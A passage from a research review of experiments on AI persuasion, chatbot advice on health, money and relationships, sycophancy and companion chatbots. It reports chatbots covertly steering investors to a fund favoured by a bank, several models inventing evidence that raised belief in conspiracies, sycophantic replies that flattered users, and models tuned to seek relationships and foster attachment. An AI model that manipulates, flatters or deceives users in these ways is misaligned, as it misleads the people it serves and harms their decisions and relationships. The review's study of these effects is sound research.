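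| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without special training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by over 20 points or cut it by almost 30, depending on which fund it promoted. The same model picked the right fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so its bad advice didn't come from a lack of knowledge. A one-line instruction that investors couldn't see was enough to make its advice worse than none.

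Bad advice did somewhat more harm than good advice did good, so by these figures the chatbot must promote the better fund in more than about 55% of cases to beat no advice. An honest chatbot would easily do this, but one that promotes whichever fund pays the bank more might not, because the bank profits most when the customer pays more.

Telling investors about the conflict of interest didn't protect them. Users of the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but they followed the advice as often as users of the neutral chatbot. They didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so a more explicit warning might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and labelling those products as sponsored made no significant difference.

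Professional financial advisers had more influence than untrained people but less than the chatbot. The stakes were small, with average earnings of £4.46, and someone choosing a real pension might take longer or ask a relative.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known benefit of AI persuasion comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 argued against their specific reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence rarely changes the minds of committed believers, because their beliefs meet needs other than accuracy.

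The result has held up with newer models. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in *Just the Facts*. Belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on the 100-point scale, compared with a 1.4-point fall in a control group that discussed something unrelated. Most people who discussed their theory still believed it afterwards, but less firmly. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% finished on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

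The same paper tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time. In these GPT-4 tests, the usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, calling the exchange a debate, and halving the length of the replies each made no clear difference. When the researchers forbade the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. The groups were too small to detect modest differences, so some of the other features may matter a little. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, which suggests that a human with the same facts could do nearly as well.

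Deference to machines doesn't seem to explain the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists when people think the AI is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots weaken conspiracy beliefs about health even though people see them as AI.

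But a method that works by supplying apparent evidence can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory, so that belief could move either way. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.9 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when told to argue for it. A companion experiment used a version without safeguards. Participants who were given arguments for the conspiracy rated them as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it. One person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% in a single conversation.

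With an added instruction to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by only 4.6 points but lowered it by 11.0. Sometimes it began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. The remaining increase in belief came partly from true statements that misled because the chatbot left out their context. Such statements are harder for a fact-checker to catch than false ones.

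Newer models varied widely in their effect. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but most of the models tested did not resist it.

Two results were hopeful. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, although people misled in ordinary life seldom get a correction straight afterwards. Arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. Many people who found a theory more plausible seem to have been wary of saying so in public.

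### How far the results travel

These experiments mostly rely on people's own ratings, and participants may report a change of mind to please the researchers. But this can't explain all of the results. Participants had the same reason to please the researchers when a chatbot argued without evidence, yet the effect was about a third as large. People in the quiz and the fund experiment also lost money by following bad advice.

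A change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gathered 17,950 responses on outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving money to charity. AI increased such actions, but its effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The best strategy for changing opinions was worse at prompting action than all eight strategies designed to prompt it. Ranking chatbots by how much they shift opinions could therefore miss those that are best at getting people to act.

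The effects of persuasion also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' UK study, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained after a month, and News Central TV reports a figure of one third for American voters. The effects on conspiracy beliefs faded less, possibly because a rebuttal of someone's own reasons is easier to remember than a general argument about policy.

Attention is probably the biggest difference between a survey and ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment on 3,160 people who used a chatbot for a month before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation on the subject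 like those in the other experiments. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the first shift would be less than 1 point and the second 9 points. A company that wanted to shift its users' politics would have to do so openly, where customers could object and laws against manipulation would be easier to enforce.

This is reassuring about politics, a subject most people seldom raise with a chatbot, but less so about advice. The man with tightness in his chest raises the subject himself, reads the reply closely and wants to be told what to do, so he is more like a participant in the fund experiment than like someone whose chatbot brings basic income into a chat about the economy. He also has much more at stake than a few pounds, which might make him more careful or more eager to be reassured. Experiments on real decisions are needed to find out whether people in his position follow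 the advice.

Across the four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants with greater trust in AI shifted their views further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users shifted theirs less. Using chatbots often may make people sceptical, or sceptical people may find more uses for chatbots.

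## Experiments on health, money and relationship advice

For a chatbot's advice to help, the model needs the right knowledge, and the user has to supply the relevant facts, recognise a good answer and act on it. Many tests of medical AI involve no users. Researchers give the model a tidy written case and mark its reply. Results have been much worse in trials with real users.

### Good diagnoses that don't reach the patient

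*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, usually a search engine.

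When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people using the same models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines named the problem more than 40% of the time, so the chatbots may have been slightly worse than search engines for diagnosis.

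About half of the mistakes seem to have come from details users left out, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but with those details it would probably have suggested gallstones. Most people don't know which details matter, so an adviser who does know should ask for them, as a doctor would have here.

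Another pair of participants started from the same facts: a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent them to the emergency room. The difference in advice is partly reasonable, because a sudden onset is an important warning sign. But the first message already contained classic signs of meningitis, so suggesting rest was wrong even without any mention of a sudden onset.

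The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that chatbot replies often mixed good and poor suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. If a chatbot lists indigestion, an ulcer and gallstones, the user still has to choose among them, even when the right condition is on the list.

Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the trial, warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Wrong answers can be, but the comparison with the control group doesn't suggest that chatbots made people's decisions about what to do any worse. People who would otherwise have searched the web gained or lost little by using a chatbot. The participants also worked from invented scenarios, whereas someone in real pain would know exactly where it hurts.

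### Newer models and missed emergencies

OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. It told the New York Times that newer models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These figures come from the company's internal data. More follow-up questions would help in cases like the gallstones, but only if users answer them well.

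Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, reports that in more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed help immediately. It also didn't consistently offer crisis resources in a case of a patient thinking about suicide. Its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or lab results, which people at home often don't have.

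Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that one kind of triage error is much more harmful than the other. Sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time and money, while keeping a sick person at home can kill them. A simple accuracy score hides this difference because it counts both errors equally. Suppose 100 people describe a tight chest after dinner and 5 of them have a heart problem. A chatbot that recommends an antacid to everyone is right 95 times. A chatbot that sends 25 people to hospital, including all 5 with heart problems, is right only 80 times but is much safer.

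The test involved no human users, so it can't show whether people now do better with a chatbot than without one. Models have also improved since early 2026. Syfrah lists a registered trial that randomly assigns laypeople to use either DeepSeek (a Chinese LLM) or a search engine, and compares their diagnoses with their unaided first guesses. Repeating trials like this with each generation of models would be more informative than another exam score.

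### Can people spot bad medical advice?

Poor advice does less damage if people recognise it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had written the rest. Physicians sorted the LLM's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the LLM's answers from the doctors'. They rated the LLM's accurate answers as more trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers as about equal to the doctors'.

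The comparison may be a little unfair to doctors. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors typically post on such forums as volunteers, and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. A short, hurried answer may have looked worse than a long AI answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Still, participants rated inaccurate AI advice about as highly as a doctor's, and a patient at home has no physician to point out that it is inaccurate.

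People did better in a smaller survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about common complaints. On a 7-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate advice about 2 points less than accurate advice. But the share who thought an inaccurate reply was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. For chest pain, 27% thought the inaccurate reply was accurate, and only 42% rejected it.

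Wording a reply confidently or tentatively made little difference, since participants thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" didn't consistently make people want a second opinion. These results are only suggestive. Denecke and Gabarron judged which replies were accurate without a clinician's help, and they used just one inaccurate reply for each complaint, so many people may have caught the heartburn error because it was especially obvious.

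### Do people act on the advice?

The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. Such studies mostly measure what people intend to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done.

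Researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Of those who got personal advice, 75.6% later reported following it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People readily follow, or say they follow, even suggestions about hobbies, so the difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide than the 75.6% figure to how much more weight they give to personal advice.

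People were not much more cautious when more depended on the advice. Participants with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow it, but 62% of them still reported doing so. Participants' likelihood of following advice did not clearly depend on how consequential or irreversible it was. These comparisons are not experimental, since people chose what to discuss, and few discussed anything desperate. The researchers had also told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

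The advice was mostly harmless. An automated filter screened every message and replaced any it judged harmful. After reviewing the messages it caught, the researchers concluded that 0.09% of all messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these messages. At that rate, a million such conversations would include about 9,600 with a potentially harmful message. The true rate could be higher, because the count excludes anything the filter missed. Instructing the model to be safe made no detectable difference.

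Following the advice did not bring a lasting gain in well-being. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to think about. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. In each group, between 6% and 8% of people had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was just as true of hobby advice, so people whose lives are already improving may simply be more likely to follow suggestions.

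Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result can't show how advice compares with no conversation. General well-being is also a poor measure of many kinds of advice. Someone who follows advice to get a mole checked or ask for a raise may have been well advised without being happier three weeks later.

### Advice that knows the user

Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal details about half of the participants who received advice. Personalizing the advice raised the share who followed it from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants who received personalized advice had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those who received impersonal advice, but no higher than the hobby group.

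*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of personalising a chatbot. For five days, 992 people had daily conversations about relationships. One group's chatbot remembered previous conversations, another's used a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, nor did it make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot over the five days and to find it more competent and useful.

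After the first session, participants were less receptive to advice from both personalised chatbots than to advice from the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon can be off-putting. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions for personalising may explain part of the difference. The gap had narrowed by the fifth session.

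The effects of personalisation on advice are thus small and not always in the same direction, much as Hackenburg and colleagues found for political persuasion. But neither trial tested anything close to the months of conversations that a commercial assistant can draw on.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The journal version of the sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit users can misjudge ethical questions, but models that reverse half of their verdicts are clearly lenient.

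The journal version also adds a third experiment to the earlier two, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. Two experiments used imagined conflicts based on the Reddit posts, and the other used participants' own conflicts. In all three, the AI either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. Participants then rated, on 7-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

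| Experiment | Effect of sycophantic advice on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the chatbot's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in real conflicts, where people already have firm views and know much more than they tell the chatbot. Even there, a single conversation lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. In messages to the other person, three-quarters of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received sycophantic advice.

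A warm, human-like tone did not change these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a human, but it did not sway them more. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which is one plausible reason for the effect. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so many of them did not realise that it was flattering them.

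It is less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the experiments had no neutral condition. They compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. This would have moved participants towards the community's verdict in the imagined disputes, but in the real ones nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

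### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this by comparing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They ran five main studies with 3,075 people in early 2026. In an additional study of 1,099 people, talking to the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This fits the suspicion that criticism produced some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

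The main studies examined how flattery affects people's other relationships. Participants wanted understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI, but wanted practical information from both about equally. The sycophantic AI provided more emotional support than the neutral one (an effect size of 0.54) and more validation (0.73), but no more useful information. After one conversation with it, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort (0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26).

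In the three-week trial, 1,364 people either had 12 chatbot conversations about personal dilemmas or, in a control group, had none. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support might do harm. People normally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one, an effect size of 0.19. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

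Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group spent just as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. The chatbots also made no difference to general mood. The lower satisfaction seems to have come from comparing other people with the chatbot, since the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. The trial can't show whether the drop in satisfaction fades as the novelty wears off or builds up over a year.

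The effects were small for everyone, and they weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI advice.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar. After five days of AI advice, people who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile didn't show this drop. The study had no group without a chatbot, so dwelling on difficult relationships for five days could partly explain the drop.

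Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI adviser, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45% preferred the neutral or challenging version, so a company that offers only a sycophantic adviser will disappoint many users.

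### Financial advice and the way people ask for it

Flattery seems to be less of a problem when people ask how to manage their money. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,000 US adults, who described their finances and wrote requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers simulated entire adult lives, with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and market returns. At each age, they sent GPT-5.2 a request written by a participant of similar age and income, updated with the simulated person's figures. A second LLM turned the advice into amounts to save and invest, and the simulated person followed it.

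The advice was mostly sensible. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that almost every simulated person had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than that. GPT-5.2 steered nearly everyone towards diversified share funds rather than individual stocks and crypto, and reduced their exposure to shares after age 45. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

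GPT-5.2 was weaker on the details. After a job loss, it told people to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid this. It was too reluctant to let retired people spend their money, and often fell back on round numbers and rules of thumb. It also let portfolios drift with the market when it should have rebalanced them. When the researchers used a structured request with full details of the person's finances, the advice on spending improved but the rebalancing did not.

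Ordinary people don't write such requests. A typical one in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* asks where to invest $50 to start with and $25 a month after that, but doesn't mention age, debts or savings. The simulated person had almost $100,000 (6%) less at age 60 after following the replies to people who had never used AI for financial advice than after following the replies to experienced users. Following the replies to people with low financial literacy cost about $50,000 (4%).

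Women's requests also led to less wealth than men's, by about $50,000 in Vereckey's account and nearly $60,000 in Blumberg's. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from what people wrote, since men mentioned "strategy" and "crypto" more often and women "family" and "grocery". The other third came from the label alone, as GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares when the same request was labelled as a woman's. It may have been adjusting for real differences, such as in life expectancy or attitudes to risk, or repeating a stereotype. Either way, users can't correct an assumption that the chatbot doesn't disclose. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

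The simulated people follow the advice perfectly, but real people may ignore it or abandon it when the market falls. Choukhmane and colleagues also left out insurance, housing and debt management, where a mistake can be costly. Good general advice doesn't guarantee impartial advice about products, as the fund-choice experiment showed. Vanguard's products appeared in 6% of replies, although fewer than 0.4% of requests mentioned the company. Recommending cheap index funds is reasonable, but a company that wanted to sell a worse fund would also value having its products recommended unprompted.

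### Why the domains differ

Vague questions reduced the quality of advice much more in the medical trial than in the financial simulations. One reason is that most people need the same basic advice about money, which is to save something, spread the risk and avoid putting everything into crypto. A chatbot can give that advice without knowing much about the person. GPT-5.2 often covered things users had forgotten to ask about. For example, it discussed the need for accessible savings in 83% of replies, though only 6% of people had raised it. But a diagnosis can depend on a single detail, such as where the pain is, and a chatbot can't fill in that detail from general knowledge.

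Users' ability to check an answer also varies. Someone choosing a fund can take a week to compare fees and read a regulator's guide. Someone with chest pain has less time and often can't judge the answer until the illness gets worse. In a quarrel, the best way to check advice is to talk to the other person, who knows the other side of the story. Sycophantic advice can make users less likely to do so, because it leaves them less willing to repair the relationship and more likely to feel they have already talked about it enough.

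Most financial errors in the simulations were gradual, and the person could correct them later. People can also repair many quarrels after bad advice, though a user who leaves a good marriage or stays with a violent partner may not get a chance to correct the mistake. A missed heart attack or case of meningitis is the hardest to correct, so a low average rate of harmful advice is less reassuring in medicine than elsewhere.

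The value of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. About 40% of Americans have worked with a human financial adviser, according to Blumberg, and many of the rest rely on relatives or a quick web search. For them, cheap and mostly sound advice is an improvement. Friends give relationship advice for free, and some know both people, so a chatbot helps most when someone has nobody else to ask. In medicine, Bean and colleagues compared chatbots mainly with search engines. The man with a tight chest is better off phoning an emergency line than using either, because a trained person will ask whether the pain has spread to his arm before he thinks to mention it.

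## Experiments on companionship and on giving AI up

Researchers study companionship mostly by asking people how lonely they feel, because there is no right answer to check against. Loneliness is the gap between the company someone has and the company they want, so a person with a busy social life can still be lonely. The usual questionnaire, from the University of California, Los Angeles, includes statements such as "I feel left out". People may answer it very differently five minutes after a friendly chat than they do two weeks later, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments.

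### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes in one of several ways. Some chatted with Jessie, an upbeat AI companion the researchers built on a version of GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie believing it was a person.

| What people did for 15 minutes | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after |
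|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to an AI they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI did about as well as the person, but the person was a paid stranger typing to another paid stranger. The groups were also small (54 people talked to the AI and 46 to a person), so the true difference could be fairly large in either direction. People who talked to the AI ended up feeling less lonely than they had predicted, so some people who would find a chatbot comforting may never try one.

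A later experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1. A bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited bot. The published version of the research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds an experiment showing that distraction and the chance to talk about oneself don't fully explain the drop in loneliness.

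The researchers told the assistant to be impersonal, so its 2.1 points probably understate what people get from the friendlier general assistants now on the market.

### Does the relief add up?

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. Every day, 314 people talked for 15 minutes to a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that, so people hadn't tired of the chatbot by the end of the week.

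Loneliness did not fall faster from day to day in the chatbot group than in the control group, as it should have if the relief had carried over to the next day. It fell by about 0.9 points a day among people using the chatbot and by 1.4 points among those who only filled in the survey. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring in themselves. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, they claim only that AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", which the data support.

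UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a harder test, run by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. They had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

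Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in a journal, but after two weeks of talking to it they were about as lonely as before.

Sam was also more empathetic than the human partners, so a lack of apparent care can't explain the result. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot doesn't provide the sense of being known by another person.

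A more mundane explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, or at least tell them about a party. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have helped. The trial can't separate these explanations, but the mundane one could account for much of the difference. It would also explain why a person did no better than an AI in the 15-minute experiment, where the two strangers had no prospect of meeting again.

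Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which limited how much any treatment could help them, although texting a peer still helped. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

In another trial, participants spent at least ten minutes almost every day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire for social connection after one week and after two. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

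But with only 183 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 can reliably detect a difference only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and every effect given below in standard deviations is less than half that size.

### When people choose how much to use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

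An earlier version of the paper reported some benefits of voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This kind of adjustment can undo the randomisation. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed used it for 4.4. Comparing people who used it for the same time therefore means comparing a typical voice user with someone who typed for longer than most. Those two people may differ in other ways, such as how much they have on their minds.

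Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. In the trial's best-known finding, those who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, so the correlation could arise without the chatbot doing any harm. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

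Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. The study had no group that avoided chatbots, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They changed the model's internal workings to give people measured doses of relationship-seeking, as in a drug trial.

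When an LLM processes a conversation, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers revise these numbers in turn before the model chooses its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own list at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original list, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. If a number in h is 0.8 and the matching number in v is 0.3, a dose of +0.5 changes the 0.8 to 0.95 and a dose of −1 changes it to 0.5. Small changes like these, made across the whole list at every word, shift the style of everything the model writes.

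To find the vector v, the researchers assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each with two replies: one in which the AI sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feeling or personal interest, and one in which it avoided this. Training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released openly, so the researchers could access its internal numbers.

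A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it by asking. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following a written instruction shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

The trial used five doses from −1 to +1. Each of the 2,028 participants stayed on one dose throughout and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters and half debated British policy. Half also had a model that remembered their earlier conversations, though this made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

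A higher dose made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. In tests over a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Participants with a relationship-seeking model probably got more flattery too, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

### Growing attachment and fading appeal

At the start of the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking models, and the rest from higher ratings for the formal ones. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

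Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of +0.5, and the friendliest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 existing models and found that the typical one released in 2025 behaved like their model at a dose of about +0.3. The models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023. Developers who tuned friendliness to users' ratings would probably end up near the dose that also produced the most attachment.

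To measure separation distress, the researchers asked people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations had finished. Those with relationship-seeking models scored 6 points higher. Sadness rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and a little faster with the relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a study that 93% said they enjoyed.

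People also felt about 10 points better understood by the relationship-seeking models. Feeling understood normally grows in a good friendship, but here it faded over the month, and it faded faster with those models than with the formal ones.

At the end, the researchers said they would shut down the servers and offered participants the chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% still chose to do it. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had had a single session. But participants said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models at similar rates overall, so this measure only weakly supports the idea that friendliness causes attachment.

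The effect on future plans is clearer. People who spent the month with a relationship-seeking model rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship again. Talking about emotional topics raised the same rating by 7.5 points. A single session had no clear effect on it a month later.

Relationship-seeking models also moved people 14 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI really is conscious, although most people still thought it wasn't.

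### What the dependency pattern means

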